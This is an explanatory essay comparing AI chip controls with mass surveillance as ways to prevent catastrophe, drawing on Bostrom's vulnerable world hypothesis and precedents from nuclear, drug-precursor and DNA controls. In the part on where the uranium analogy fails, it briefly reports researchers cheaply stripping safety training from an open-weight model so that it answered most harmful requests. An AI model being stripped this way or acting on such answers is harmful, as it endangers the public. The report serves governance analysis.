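# Controlling AI hardware instead of watching people as a way to prevent AI catastrophe

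## What is the choice between watching people and controlling hardware?

A government can try to prevent the misuse of a dangerous technology in two ways. It can monitor people closely enough to step in before anyone carries out the forbidden act, which is called preventive policing. Or it can control something physical that the act requires, and watch people much less closely. For artificial intelligence, that would be the AI chip, a processor designed for the calculations of large AI models and used mainly in data centres. Hardware control means any rule or device that tracks, restricts or sets conditions on access to these chips, such as an export licence, a register of owners, a requirement that sellers check who their customers are, or a function built into the chip itself.

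Catching every would-be mass murderer would require watching more or less everybody, whereas hardware control would apply to the very few people who will ever own a data centre. That makes hardware control attractive to anyone who takes the danger seriously and dislikes surveillance, provided it works. The best-known argument that nothing short of mass surveillance would work in general is in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019).

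### The urn and the easy bomb

Bostrom pictures invention as drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed or moderately harmful). A black ball would be a technology that destroys, invariably or by default, the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn one yet, which he attributes to luck rather than careful policy. Balls can't be put back, because a technology can't be un-invented.

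His main illustration is an alternative history. In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard conceived of the nuclear chain reaction. A real atomic bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very hard to make. Suppose it had needed only a piece of metal between two sheets of glass, and a battery. Szilard could not have told his colleagues why they must stop publishing without spreading the secret, and without an explanation they would have had little reason to stop. If the US government had then shut down university physics, the expelled students would have tried to guess the reason, and scientists abroad would have discovered how to make the bomb independently.

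The remaining option is to control the materials. The government could seize batteries and ban glass, but it could hardly get rid of metal. Broken glass would lie around for years, and some people would have hidden their batteries. In the version of the story that Bostrom calls optimistic, the authorities end up enforcing the ban with paid informants, raids on private homes and continuous digital monitoring. So controlling materials can lead to surveillance of people when the materials are common enough.

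From here he moves to the general claim. The vulnerable world hypothesis is that, if technology keeps developing, it will at some point include capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation "extremely likely", unless civilisation has sufficiently left what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. That condition has three features:

1. States have a limited capacity for preventive policing. They cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing illegal things, even things that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly oppose.
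2. The world has a limited capacity for global governance, so it has no dependable way of solving coordination problems between states when vital security interests are at stake.
3. Motives are diverse. Many people and states act largely out of self-interest, and a few actors, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves.

Bostrom also defines "devastation", as an event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population or a fall of more than half in world economic output that lasts over a decade. He sets the threshold well short of extinction because he wants to know when the default condition becomes bad enough to outweigh reasonable objections to leaving it, and for most people the destruction of several regions would be bad enough.

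In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the physicist and writer Michael Nielsen (2023) offers a rough opposite, the Friendly World Hypothesis, which holds that such capabilities are extremely unlikely ever to arrive, even if the world stays semi-anarchic. He treats the two hypotheses as ends of a continuum. He also argues that whether a simple recipe for catastrophe exists depends on what the world contains as well as on physics, which matters for any scheme of material control. For example, whether a pathogen can cause a pandemic depends on which antibodies people's immune systems can make. Similarly, a bomb built from glass and batteries would be a catastrophe only in a world where both are plentiful.

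### Type-1 vulnerability, and why "almost all" is not enough

Bostrom sorts vulnerabilities into four types. They differ in who does the damage and why, and so in what could prevent it.

| Type | How the damage comes about | Example | Main remedy discussed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Type-1 | Mass destruction becomes so easy that a few ill-disposed people suffice | Easy nuclear bombs | Preventive policing, with global governance where some states refuse to police |
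| Type-2a | Powerful actors, usually states, gain incentives to use devastating force | A nuclear first strike that is safe for the attacker | Global governance |
| Type-2b | Very many actors each have a reason to do slight damage, which adds up | Much worse global warming | Global governance, with closer policing where the acts are hard to observe |
| Type-0 | A technology carries a hidden risk, and well-meaning people set it off | A physics experiment that destroys the planet | More caution by whoever goes first |

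AI fits more than one of Bostrom's types. He gives a race to build superintelligent machines as a possible example of Type-2a, since a leading developer may have to choose between launching an unsafe system and losing to someone who takes more risks. But the argument for watching whole populations rests on Type-1.

Whether a technology creates a Type-1 vulnerability depends on both how easy it is to use and how destructive it is, so it need not be able to end the world in one go. If a team of five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear device, most cities would probably survive, and Bostrom doubts that this would qualify. A pathogen that kills billions would easily qualify if the same team could release it with the same effort, because one success anywhere would be enough. City-destroying bombs that are easy to make also qualify, because hundreds of people would each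 destroy a city without needing to coordinate.

Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to an "apocalyptic residual" that no threat of punishment can deter. This estimate is his judgement rather than a measurement. One in a million is 8,100 people in a world population of 8.1 billion, the figure given by the accountancy body ICAEW.

Devastation by the 15 per cent standard means about 1.2 billion deaths. If 8,100 people each carry out one attack, each attack has to kill about 150,000 people, the population of a modest city, to reach that total. If the police stop 99 per cent of the attackers, 81 attacks still get through. With bombs that each destroy a city of that size, those attacks would kill about 12 million people, which is horrific but far below the devastation threshold. With the pathogen, a single attack would be enough to pass it. Even if the police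 stop 99.99 per cent of attackers, there is a slightly better than even chance that at least one succeeds, assuming each attempt is independent of the others. This is why Bostrom asks for "extremely effective" policing, and why ordinary good policing, which has never come close to eliminating murder, would not be enough.

### The High-tech Panopticon

What would policing of that quality look like? Bostrom describes one version, which he calls the High-tech Panopticon.

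Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, fitted with microphones and with cameras pointing in several directions. The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and audio. Software classifies what the wearer is doing in real time from hand movements, nearby objects and other cues. If the software flags something suspicious, it relays the feed to a human "freedom officer" at a monitoring station. The officer can speak to the wearer through the tag to ask for an explanation or a better view, and can send an inspector, a rapid response unit or a drone. A wearer who carries on after repeated warnings may face arrest or another penalty. People may take the tag off only in places that have adequate sensors of their own, which includes most indoor spaces and vehicles.

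To protect privacy, software blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces and name tags until they are needed for an investigation. Software and human overseers also monitor the officers. In one variant, a hundred randomly chosen citizens first see an anonymised clip, and the authorities receive the identifiable version only if at least ten of them think it worth investigating. These protections don't reduce how much the system collects. Bostrom notes that the authorities would not need to break encryption, because they could see what people type and what is on their screens.

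He says that if a year of monitoring came down to about US$140 per person, the whole world could be covered for less than 1 per cent of world output. He offers the $140 as a condition, not an estimate, and doesn't break it down into devices, data, software and staff. For 8.1 billion people, the bill would be $1.13 trillion a year. The World Bank's *Gross Domestic Product for World* (2026) puts output at market exchange rates at $111.7 trillion in 2024 and $118.4 trillion in 2025, so the bill would be 1.02 per cent of output in 2024 and 0.96 per cent in 2025. World output is larger at purchasing-power parity, which adjusts for the fact that a dollar buys more in poorer countries. International Monetary Fund projections reported by Statistics Times (2024) put it at $194.6 trillion in 2024, which would make the bill 0.58 per cent.

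So the claim holds comfortably at purchasing-power parity. At market rates it has only just become true, partly because inflation has raised output in current dollars while the estimated cost stays fixed at $140 per person. It was not true at market rates around the time of publication. The World Bank's *Gross Domestic Product for World* (2025), an earlier edition of the same series, puts output in 2020 at $85.9 trillion, and 1 per cent of that would have paid for about 6.1 billion people, well over a billion too few. Which measure is better depends on what the money buys, since cameras trade at world prices while officers earn local wages. On either measure, expense is not a good reason to reject the Panopticon, because it would cost about as much as things that governments already do, and Bostrom thinks it might pay for itself through lower crime.

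Bostrom argues against waiting until a black ball comes into view before building the system, because a reliable one would take many years to build, while the warning could be as short as hours or days, for instance if a blogger explained how anyone could turn a new biology paper into a weapon. He suggests that a state could build the capacity and leave most of it switched off. He concedes that this risks "turnkey totalitarianism", and that safeguards, such as requiring several independent parties to consent before the system operates, might or might not work in practice.

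### What Bostrom does not claim

Bostrom has said that the paper "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance", though some people have read it as a campaign for neck-worn cameras. He was responding to Cherwell, Oxford's student newspaper, which reported that he had argued in favour of mass surveillance. The report, *Mass surveillance could save us from extinction, claims Professor* (April 2019), followed his on-stage conversation with the head of TED, *How civilization could destroy itself* (2019), and included his correction. He told the newspaper that, according to the paper, a general capacity to withstand black balls would require extremely effective preventive policing, supported by mass surveillance, and ways of resolving the worst global coordination problems.

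The paper supports what he said. Bostrom says it is an open question whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. He claims to have found one reason for stronger surveillance and global governance, and says this reason is stronger the more likely the hypothesis is to be true. He also lists reasons against them: despots could protect themselves from rebellion, a majority could impose its views on every part of life, and people who believe they are always being recorded could become timid and conventional. He declines to say whether the reasons for or against are stronger.

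His views have changed little since. In a later podcast interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *The Path to Utopia, with Nick Bostrom*, he said that he chose the name "freedom tag" to stress its Orwellian character. He said his gut sympathies were with individuals against the state apparatus, but he was "more on the agnostic end" about whether pervasive monitoring would make the future better or worse. In Gulan Media's *Professor Nick Bostrom to Gulan*, an interview online by February 2026, he said that AI and biotechnology were "still at least a little bit off" from being able to make civilisation vulnerable in this sense.

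Surveillance comes out on top as a general solution because nobody knows what the next technology will be or how dangerous it will be, and a system that watches everything everyone does can work without that knowledge. For a particular technology with known ingredients, something narrower might be enough.

### Where hardware control fits

Bostrom starts with two very broad remedies and also considers narrower ones, including hardware control, though he doesn't call it that. He thinks giving up technological development altogether would itself be a catastrophe, but that it makes sense to slow particular dangerous lines of work and speed up protective ones.

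Changing people's motives looks weak against Type-1 threats. Halving the apocalyptic residual might reduce the risk by only 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows how many attackers a future technology would require, and the number could lie anywhere across several orders of magnitude. If the number required is about as likely to be one as ten, a hundred or a thousand, halving the number available helps only when the world had just barely enough attackers. The range from one attacker to 8,100 spans about 3.9 powers of ten, and a halving covers 0.3 of a power of ten, or roughly 8 per cent of the range.

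Then come five specific countermeasures:

- Preventing dangerous information from spreading is a stopgap at best, because other people can rediscover it.
- Deterrence fails against people who do not care about being caught.
- More caution and risk assessment does next to nothing about a Type-1 threat, since the careful are not the problem.
- Surveillance with the power to intervene points towards the general solution, though it cannot by itself make states cooperate.
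- Restricting access to materials, instruments and infrastructure is "a great way to mitigate some kinds of (gray-ball) threats".

Controlling AI chips belongs under the last of these. Bostrom praises this method but says it is useless if too many parts of the economy need the ingredients, or if the ingredients are already everywhere when somebody has the dangerous idea. Both are true of glass, metal and batteries, so the method would not work for them.

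**Hardware control has an advantage over surveillance only while a dangerous AI capability depends on something scarce.** A government can then guard the scarce thing and leave most people alone. If the capability depends only on things that people already have at home, guarding them means searching homes.

Nuclear weapons show how much one scarce ingredient can do. Nielsen recalls the American bomb designer Ted Taylor, who said that a crude bomb able to knock down the World Trade Center would take about a dozen kilos of plutonium-oxide powder, high explosives and a few things from a hardware store. No easy way of making the powder is known, and treaty controls cover its distribution. The scarcity of fissile material is a large part of why Bostrom can call nuclear weapons a grey ball and not a black one. (Why it is easier to control a material of this kind than to police intentions, and whether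 chips resemble it, is a separate matter.)

He recommends starting with targeted measures like these. His examples, all from biology, are tracking key equipment, checking the customers of biotech suppliers, and having a few closely monitored firms synthesise DNA as a service so that not everyone owns a synthesis machine. He warns that such protection covers only some scenarios and "might be temporary".

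### What AI is made of

Applying the condition requires knowing the ingredients of AI. A present-day AI model is a very large file of numbers, called parameters or weights, plus some ordinary software that calculates with them. Training sets the numbers. The software predicts some piece of data, such as the next word in a text, and an automatic procedure adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. These steps repeat an enormous number of times. Inference is the use of the finished model. Someone enters a question, and the computer calculates an answer without changing the parameters.

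The usual unit for all this calculation is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on real numbers, such as a single addition or multiplication. A common rule of thumb for language models is that training takes about six FLOP per parameter for every token of training text, a token being a word or part of a word. Take a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens:

6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) ≈ 6 × 10^24 FLOP

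Suppose one AI chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. It would take about 500 years to perform 6 × 10^24 operations, but 10,000 of these chips working together would take about 18 days.

Inference takes far less computation per use, at about two FLOP per parameter per token. A thousand-word answer from the same model takes roughly 2 × 10^14 FLOP, or half a second of one chip's time, so the training run uses as much computation as about 35 billion such answers. (Models that write out long reasoning before they answer use much more.) These are round numbers for illustration, but the gap matters a great deal for control because training a large model takes thousands of chips at once, whereas using one may take very few.

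AI chips are special because they do huge numbers of simple calculations side by side, and fast connections let thousands of them work on one model. Developers therefore keep them together in data centres, large buildings with heavy power supplies and cooling. Many users don't own the chips but rent time on them from cloud companies over the internet, so a customer in one country can train a model on machines in another. A regulator who knows where every chip is may still not know who is using it, unless the cloud company knows. In this respect, renting chips is much like ordering DNA from one of Bostrom's monitored suppliers.

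The finished model can also travel. Some developers keep the file on their own servers and let people use it only through an online service, so they can refuse a request or cut off a user. Others publish the file. Anyone with enough hardware can run or alter such an open-weight model, and nobody can recall the copies. The hardware required may not be much. A model with 70 billion parameters, each compressed to half a byte, takes up 35 gigabytes, which a well-equipped desktop computer can hold in memory.

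AI can fall on either side of Bostrom's condition. If a dangerous capability exists only in models that take thousands of AI chips to train, and the developers keep the model files private, then the chips are an ingredient that can be controlled, as plutonium is for nuclear weapons. If someone publishes a model with that capability and it runs on a desktop computer, the only ingredient left to control is the desktop computer, and banning those would be as impractical as banning glass.

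## When does controlling a material work better than policing people?

To prevent an attack, police have to work out who intends one. Suppose a monitoring system flagged all of the roughly 8,100 people in Bostrom's apocalyptic residual and only one in a thousand innocent people. It would still flag 8.1 million innocent people, about a thousand for each real attacker, and police would have to investigate them all.

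In principle, controlling a material avoids this problem, because whoever guards it needs to know only who holds it and whether any is missing. In practice, some material controls barely affect the public, while others have produced records of what millions of people bought at the pharmacy. Governments have used or considered such controls for nuclear material, an ingredient of cold medicine, bomb-making chemicals and made-to-order DNA. The differences between these cases suggest what to expect from controls on AI chips.

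### Nuclear material: close surveillance of a few

Controlling plutonium and highly enriched uranium is largely bookkeeping. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) describes how records track who produces the material, where it goes, and how its holders use and dispose of it. National authorities and the International Atomic Energy Agency check these records through inspections, remote monitoring and serial numbers. Enrichment plants get particular attention because they determine a state's "breakout time", the shortest time in which it could make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb.

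The agency's inspectors cover more than a thousand facilities and other locations. People who work with weapons material give up a good deal of privacy. In the United States, they go through background checks, drug tests and psychological assessments. But there are few of them, and they chose the job. The general public never comes into contact with the system, because people don't need plutonium in their daily lives.

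Controls on nuclear material have a good record. Nine states have nuclear weapons, but as far as anyone knows no non-state group has ever had one. Sastry and colleagues count no instance of nuclear terrorism in nearly 80 years, and think the controls "likely deserve some credit". It is hard to say how much, because nobody knows how many groups would have tried if the material had been on sale, and a bomb is difficult to build even with the material. The controls have worked less well against determined governments. North Korea, for example, expanded its nuclear programme partly through illegal networks. But in a Type-1 vulnerability the danger comes from individuals and small groups, so it matters more that controls work against them than against governments.

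Even this control depends on uranium being hard to enrich, which could change. Bostrom would discourage research into laser isotope separation, an enrichment method, because any technique that needs less energy or a smaller plant would weaken that barrier. He would accept slightly more expensive nuclear power as a result.

### Cold medicine: the same chemical, controlled at two points

Methamphetamine is a synthetic drug whose main precursors (the chemicals that producers start from) are ephedrine and pseudoephedrine. Few factories make these chemicals because the industrial process is large and complex. But pseudoephedrine is also an ordinary decongestant, so a government can control the supply near the factory, where it deals with a handful of firms, or at the pharmacy counter, where it deals with everyone who buys the medicine. The United States has tried both, and economists have measured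 the results.

*The War on Drugs* (Dobkin and Nicosia, 2009) examined what happened after federal agents shut down two suppliers in mid-1995 that had provided more than half of the precursors used for methamphetamine nationally. The interruption was abrupt, so the study could compare records of prices, hospital admissions, drug treatment and arrests from before and after it. The price tripled and purity fell from 90 to 20 per cent. Amphetamine-related hospital admissions fell by half, treatment admissions by 35 per cent, and use among people under arrest by 55 per cent. The study found no substantial reduction in property or violent crime.

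These effects did not last. After four months the drug was as cheap as before. After eighteen months it was nearly as pure, and almost as many people were being arrested or admitted to hospital or drug treatment, most likely because producers had found other sources of the chemicals.

A before-and-after comparison can't separate the fading of the crackdown from anything else that changed in the drug market after 1995. Dobkin and Nicosia acknowledge this weakness in a later paper with Weinberg, *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?* (2013). They also point out that the episode was far from typical, and was probably among the largest and most abrupt cuts in drug supply in any developed country in 40 years. So we can't assume that the eighteen-month figure applies to other materials. The evidence for the immediate effect is stronger, partly because it has been seen more than once.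 An editorial in the journal *Addiction*, *Does precursor regulation make a difference?* (2003), discusses a study by Cunningham and Liu in which three precursor rules, from 1989, 1995 and 1997, each led to a sharp fall in methamphetamine-related hospital admissions in three western states. A fourth rule failed, which the editorial attributes to poor targeting.

That the government needed a new rule every few years is itself informative. In 1988 Congress regulated the precursors in bulk powder and left processed forms alone. In 1993 it added over-the-counter ephedrine products such as tablets. In 1996 it tightened the rules on larger sales of medicines but exempted blister packs, and in 2000 it lowered the size limit and kept the exemption. Each time, according to Dobkin and colleagues, producers switched to whatever the law still left unregulated, and in the end that was the ordinary cold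 medicine on the pharmacy shelf. Between 2004 and 2006, 35 states restricted its sale, and a federal law covered the whole country from 2006. **A control that began with bulk chemical dealers had reached people with colds, and it got there through a series of reasonable attempts to close a gap.**

The federal law limits how much a customer may buy and requires shops to keep what the Congressional Research Service's *Methamphetamine* calls "a registry of purchasers". Customers must show identification to buy. Many states have moved the registry online, so a shop can refuse a sale if the customer has already bought the permitted amount elsewhere.

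The figures for this system come from organisations that run or favour it. NADDI, an association of drug diversion investigators that offers the tracking system to states, counted 45,000 participating retailers in 2017 and 9,500 police officers who used the system that year to identify, arrest or prosecute people. It also counted 1.79 million boxes blocked from sale. Equifax, which markets the system, reports more than 120,000 logged purchases a day, or about 44 million a year. A pharmacist wrote in Drug Topics that 15 million people a year rely on these medicines.

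Dobkin and colleagues compared states that passed these laws early with states that passed them later. This was a stronger design than the 1995 study had, because events that affected the whole country would show up in both groups. The laws reduced the number of methamphetamine laboratories by 36 per cent. Most of the lost laboratories were small, so domestic production fell by less, about 25 per cent. Having fewer laboratories was still a benefit, because they produce toxic waste. But Dobkin and colleagues found no rise in the quality-adjusted price, no significant change in consumption as measured by drug tests at work and in hospital, and no change in arrests. People apparently bought methamphetamine from outside their state instead, and imports from Mexico rose at around that time.

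Even the fall in laboratories was partly temporary. GAO's *Drug Control* (2013), a report by the auditors of the US Congress, found that laboratory incidents declined through 2007 and then rose again, after people changed how they acquired the medicine and how they made the drug. According to the report's abstract at NCJRS, a US Justice Department reference service, electronic tracking had not reduced the incidents either. Tracking can stop one person from buying too much, but it had little effect on "smurfing", in which a group of people each buy the permitted amount for somebody else.

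NADDI's own account is more cheerful. It lists a 67 per cent fall in laboratory seizures between 2012 and 2016 among the successes of its system. The price of the drug suggests a different explanation. *Methamphetamine Use and Emergency Department Utilization*, a hospital study that cites federal data, reports that Mexico had become the major supplier. Between 2007 and 2015 the price per pure gram fell from $152 to $66 while purity rose from 56 to 92 per cent. If the pharmacy log had been starving the market, the price should have gone up. American laboratories may have closed largely because they couldn't compete. The drug is still plentiful: DEA's *Drug Cases Submitted to Participating Federal, State, and Local Laboratories* shows methamphetamine as 28.7 per cent of all the substances that forensic laboratories identified in cases from 2025, more than twice the share of fentanyl. (This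 counts what police send for testing, which isn't the same as what people take.)

The action against two suppliers temporarily halved hospital admissions and required nothing of the public, whereas the pharmacy rules required identification tens of millions of times a year and had no detectable effect on consumption. The comparison is imperfect because the market changed a good deal in the ten years between them. Still, it suggests that where in the supply chain a government controls a material can matter as much as which material it controls.

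### Bomb chemicals and made-to-order DNA

The European Union has faced a similar problem with explosives precursors, chemicals that have lawful uses in farming, cleaning and industry but can also go into home-made bombs. Regulation 2019/1148, which has applied since February 2021, relies less on logging the public than the American medicine rules do. It bars consumers from buying the most dangerous chemicals above set concentrations. Member states may license exceptions, but applicants must show a need and pass a background check. Business customers must prove their identity and state their trade and intended use, and the seller keeps that information for 18 months. Sellers and online marketplaces must also report suspicious transactions within 24 hours.

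Most shoppers therefore have no form to fill in, because they never wanted the stronger product or can make do with a weaker one. The paperwork falls on businesses and a few hobbyists. The American rules couldn't easily work this way, because millions of people wanted the restricted medicine itself. Nobody can say with much confidence how many bombings the regulation has prevented. Such attacks are rare and their number depends on many other things, so a change of a few could easily be chance.

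DNA synthesis is closer to the case of AI. Laboratories send a genetic sequence to a company, which makes the DNA and ships it. A careful supplier checks who the customer is and compares each order with the sequences of known dangerous pathogens. Bostrom's plan for a few monitored providers would build on this screening. He would add background checks for staff in some types of laboratory and licences for amateur biologists. He reasons that a new technique is often hard to use for its first few years, so only specialists in certain laboratories could misuse it, and vetting them would reduce the danger while others prepare defences.

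The advantage of screening DNA orders is that the supplier can see what it is making, so it can approve most orders on their contents without judging the customer. Screening stops working once customers own good DNA-making machines. There has been no series of attacks with made-to-order DNA from which to measure the effect of screening, so the case for it rests on argument rather than results.

| Control | Lawful handlers | What ordinary buyers disclose | Effect |
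| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nuclear material | Staff at something over a thousand sites | Nothing, as there are no ordinary buyers | No known nuclear terrorism; nine nuclear-armed states |
| Pseudoephedrine, United States | About 45,000 retailers and 15 million buyers a year | Identity and every purchase | 36 per cent fewer laboratories; no detected change in consumption |
| Explosives precursors, European Union | Many shops, farms and other businesses | Usually nothing; a licence requires proof of need and a background check | Attacks are too rare for a clear measurement |
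| DNA synthesis | Synthesis companies and the laboratories they supply | Identity and the sequence ordered, where the supplier screens | No series of attacks to measure against |

Controlling a material works better when there is no other way to get the same result, few parties can make the material, and someone would notice if some went missing. How many people the control inconveniences depends on how many have a lawful reason to hold the material. Pseudoephedrine has fairly few producers but many lawful users, which is why controlling it gave such different results at the two ends of its supply chain.

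Controls on rare, single-purpose inputs affect few people's privacy, but controlling common inputs with everyday uses means keeping lists of customers. Even a long list doesn't guarantee that the control works.

### Are AI chips more like plutonium or cold medicine?

Sastry and colleagues argue that compute is easier to govern than the other ingredients of AI because it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and its supply chain is very concentrated.

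Large-scale training is detectable because the data centres it needs are hard to hide. They can cover several football fields and cost up to several billion dollars, and their owners need permits and an electricity connection. Most are visible in satellite images. An owner could put one underground or inside another industrial site, though when the paper appeared nobody had demonstrated this for an AI supercomputer. Finding the building doesn't reveal what the computers inside are doing.

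Chips are what economists call excludable, meaning the owner can keep other people from using them. A cloud company can refuse a customer, if necessary by unplugging the network cable. Hackers may get in, but the owner can remove them after noticing the intrusion. A chip also has limited capacity, so two users can't both have all of it at once.

AI chips are quantifiable. A regulator can count them and look up how many operations each performs per second, how much memory it has and how fast it exchanges data with other chips. Together, the count and specifications give a reasonable estimate of the largest model the owner could train.

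The fourth property, the concentrated supply chain, is the closest parallel to the two suppliers of 1995. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips. It prints their circuits with extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. A newcomer can't catch up quickly, because these machines took decades and billions of dollars to develop. Nvidia had over 90 per cent of the market for designing data-centre graphics processors, the most common kind of AI chip, at the time of the paper. For comparison, Sastry and colleagues cite a count of between 6 and 59 manufacturers for each kind of export-controlled dual-use nuclear equipment.

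The other ingredients are much harder to control. Once somebody publishes a dataset or an algorithm, others can easily copy it, so removing the original from its website achieves little. In the 1970s the US government tried and failed to restrict access to RSA, an encryption algorithm. A model's weights are also a file, so a thief can copy them and leave the original in place. The paper rates each ingredient as high, medium or low on the four properties, based on informed judgement rather than measurement. Compute is rated "high" on all four. The only other "high" rating is for finished models, because so few organisations make them.

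AI development also depends on researchers and engineers. A government could try to control AI by watching them, but that would be policing people again. Sastry and colleagues think that privacy and freedom of association and thought rightly limit this approach, and that a person's contribution is hard to measure anyway.

AI chips are rare, much like nuclear material. The paper estimates that data-centre AI chips made up less than 1 per cent of all high-end chips produced in 2022, and about one in 400,000 of all chips of any kind. Production has grown greatly since, but even a fiftyfold increase in their share would make them only one chip in 8,000. A rule that covers only these chips would not affect laptops, phones or games consoles.

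AI chips, however, have many uses. The same chips can train a model that helps design a pathogen or one that translates recipes. Unlike weapons-grade uranium, ten thousand AI chips are not suspicious in themselves, because a company can hold that many for ordinary business. Chips fit the plutonium pattern only because so few parties hold them in large numbers. A regulator who wants to stop the dangerous uses and permit the rest therefore has to learn something about what the holders are doing, which an inspector counting plutonium mostly does not have to do.

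### Where the uranium analogy fails

Proposals for chip control often borrow from nuclear policy. They usually compare chip factories to mines, and training a model to enriching uranium. Sastry and colleagues find the analogy encouraging but admit that it is inexact. A chip does the processing, so it is more like a centrifuge than the uranium inside, and a data centre is like an enrichment plant.

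Chips are easier to smuggle than uranium or plutonium because they don't emit radiation, which helps border guards find nuclear material and lets inspectors check what a container holds. Nuclear controls also developed over decades and in response to crises, so they aren't an example of a system that governments designed in advance.

The more serious difference is that stealing an AI model's weights gives the thief a finished product, while stealing a nuclear weapon's design does not. The thief of a weapon design still has to find the material, which is why published information about bomb design has often not been enough for a country to build one. Running a stolen model takes far less compute than training it did, and the thief can give copies to others without giving up the original. In the paper's words, there are "no obvious parallels in nuclear proliferation to the release of model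 weights". Controlling the hardware used for training would therefore do very little to stop a model from spreading after its weights were stolen.

Safety features in the model don't restore the barrier. Sastry and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers removed the safety training from Llama 2 Chat, an open-weight model from Meta, using one graphics processor and $200. The altered model answered the vast majority of harmful requests. Uranium control still works if information occasionally leaks, but chip control also requires developers to keep their model files secure, which is a separate task from counting chips.

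Physics limits how far engineers can reduce the amount of fissile material a bomb needs. But the number of chips needed for a given AI capability has kept falling, so chip controls need regular revision.

### The argument, premise by premise

The case for hardware control as an alternative to mass surveillance can go as follows.

1. Some AI systems could cause a catastrophe, or enable a small group of people to cause one.
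2. Nobody can build such a system without a very large number of AI chips.
3. Governments can find out who holds chips in such numbers, and can deny them to particular parties.
4. The developers who do get the chips keep the finished model away from people who would misuse it.
5. Controlling the chips intrudes on far fewer people, and less deeply, than any policing of the population that would protect equally well against these systems.
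6. Where two measures protect equally well, a government should choose the less intrusive one.
7. So, for AI systems of this kind, governments should control chips rather than place the population under surveillance.

Premises 1 to 4 are empirical. Premise 5 is partly empirical, because one can count the people affected, and partly a judgement about which intrusions are worse. Premise 6 is a moral claim that few people would reject.

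Premise 1 is a forecast, and someone who thinks it false needs neither chip control nor surveillance. Premise 2 holds for the largest general-purpose models but not for some narrower ones. Sastry and colleagues name small, specialised models as a weakness of the whole approach. They expect better software and hardware to make more capabilities available on computers that nobody could sensibly regulate.

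The evidence for premise 3 is good for new chips, since so few firms make them, but weaker for chips that have already left the factory. After the United States restricted exports to China, buyers turned to smuggling, to chips just outside the rules and to renting from cloud companies abroad. These workarounds resemble the blister pack. In the longer run, the restrictions also give China a reason to build its own supply chain, which would break up the concentration that makes premise 3 plausible.

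Premise 4 is easy to overlook because it isn't about hardware. Without it, the argument fails even if every chip is accounted for, because a licensed developer could legally train a dangerous model and then publish it, or a spy could steal it. A government could try to make premise 4 true by requiring developers to maintain good security and not publish their models as conditions of getting the chips. The premise would still have to hold every time, since a single release may be enough to cause a catastrophe.

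Sastry and colleagues conclude that regulators need rules on developing AI models as well as on using them. Someone could object that there is a third option besides controlling chips and watching people, which is to let everyone train models and regulate only their use. Most industries may build what they like, and the law steps in when a product does harm. Sastry and colleagues give two reasons why AI is different. A copy of a model can run on relatively little hardware, so regulators would find it extremely hard to know where all the copies are. Some harms would also spread far beyond the place where somebody first used the model. A pathogen design, for instance, would be dangerous no matter how small the project that produced it. Rules on use alone would protect against the worst cases only if the authorities could see what people were running on their own computers, which is a form of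 the surveillance that chip control is meant to avoid.

They accept that the law usually does better to punish harm afterwards than to restrict people beforehand. They make an exception for harms too large for anyone to compensate, and would use chip controls only to prevent those harms.

A condition in Premise 5 favours surveillance in one respect. Bostrom's Panopticon would protect against catastrophes of all kinds, while chip control can match it only against AI catastrophes.

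### How many parties would a government have to deal with?

The numerical part of premise 5 looks strong. In 2023 Lennart Heim, then a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, estimated that fewer than 100 organisations worldwide, and probably fewer than 30, were using over 1,000 chips for a couple of months at a time. He gave the estimate to Rob Wiblin of the careers charity 80,000 Hours in the interview *Lennart Heim on the compute governance era and what has to come after*.

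A hundred organisations among 8.1 billion people is one for every 81 million people. The American cold-medicine rules apply to 150,000 times as many buyers in a single country.

This estimate is historical and the number today must be higher. A thousand chips at 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second would perform about 2 × 10^24 operations in two months, a third of what the 70-billion-parameter model in the earlier example needs. Heim put the cost of such runs in the single-digit millions of dollars, which a great many companies could pay if they wanted to. The count of sites is equally old. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate of about 140 data centres in 2023 with a power capacity above 100 megawatts, the size that the largest cloud companies typically build, and the industry has built many more since then. (Not all of these were full of AI chips, and some organisations used several.)

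Premise 5 doesn't depend on a precise figure for 2026. It would hold even if Heim's upper estimate had become too low by a factor of a hundred, in which case 10,000 organisations would now use chips on this scale, or one for every 810,000 people. If governments followed the nuclear example, they would also vet the staff who could steal an AI model. Ten vetted employees per organisation would make 100,000 people, or one in 81,000 of the world's population.

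Governments can also limit the number of parties they have to monitor by applying rules only above a high threshold. Heim suggested a registry of everyone with more than 5,000 chips. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, proposed identity checks on foreign customers who rent enough compute for a training run of 10^26 operations. Sastry and colleagues put the price of renting that much at no less than $100 million, and say that no individual consumer, university laboratory or start-up would operate at that level. The hourly price and efficiency they assume give a figure of about $520 million, since $100 million would pay for a run the size of GPT-4's, which was a fifth as large. At either price, the customers would be large companies and governments. The drawback of a high threshold is that everything below it goes unchecked, which matters more as smaller runs produce more capable models.

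The number of regulated parties depends most on what governments want to know. A cloud company is a single entry in a register of chip owners, but it rents its machines to many customers, and its business depends on not looking at what they do with them. Heim's example is Netflix, which runs on Amazon's computers even though Amazon has a rival video service. If governments ask only who owns or rents very large quantities of chips, the number stays in the hundreds or thousands. If they also ask what everyone with a cloud account is computing, it is closer to the number of people who buy cold medicine.

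## What would hardware controls learn about the people who use computers?

Authorities can use hardware controls to learn which company owns a group of AI chips, which building the chips are in, who rents them, what sort of work they are doing or, in principle, what data passes through them. Each of these comes closer to the individual user than the one before. The controls the United States has adopted so far extend only to who rents the chips. Going further would require technology that only partly exists.

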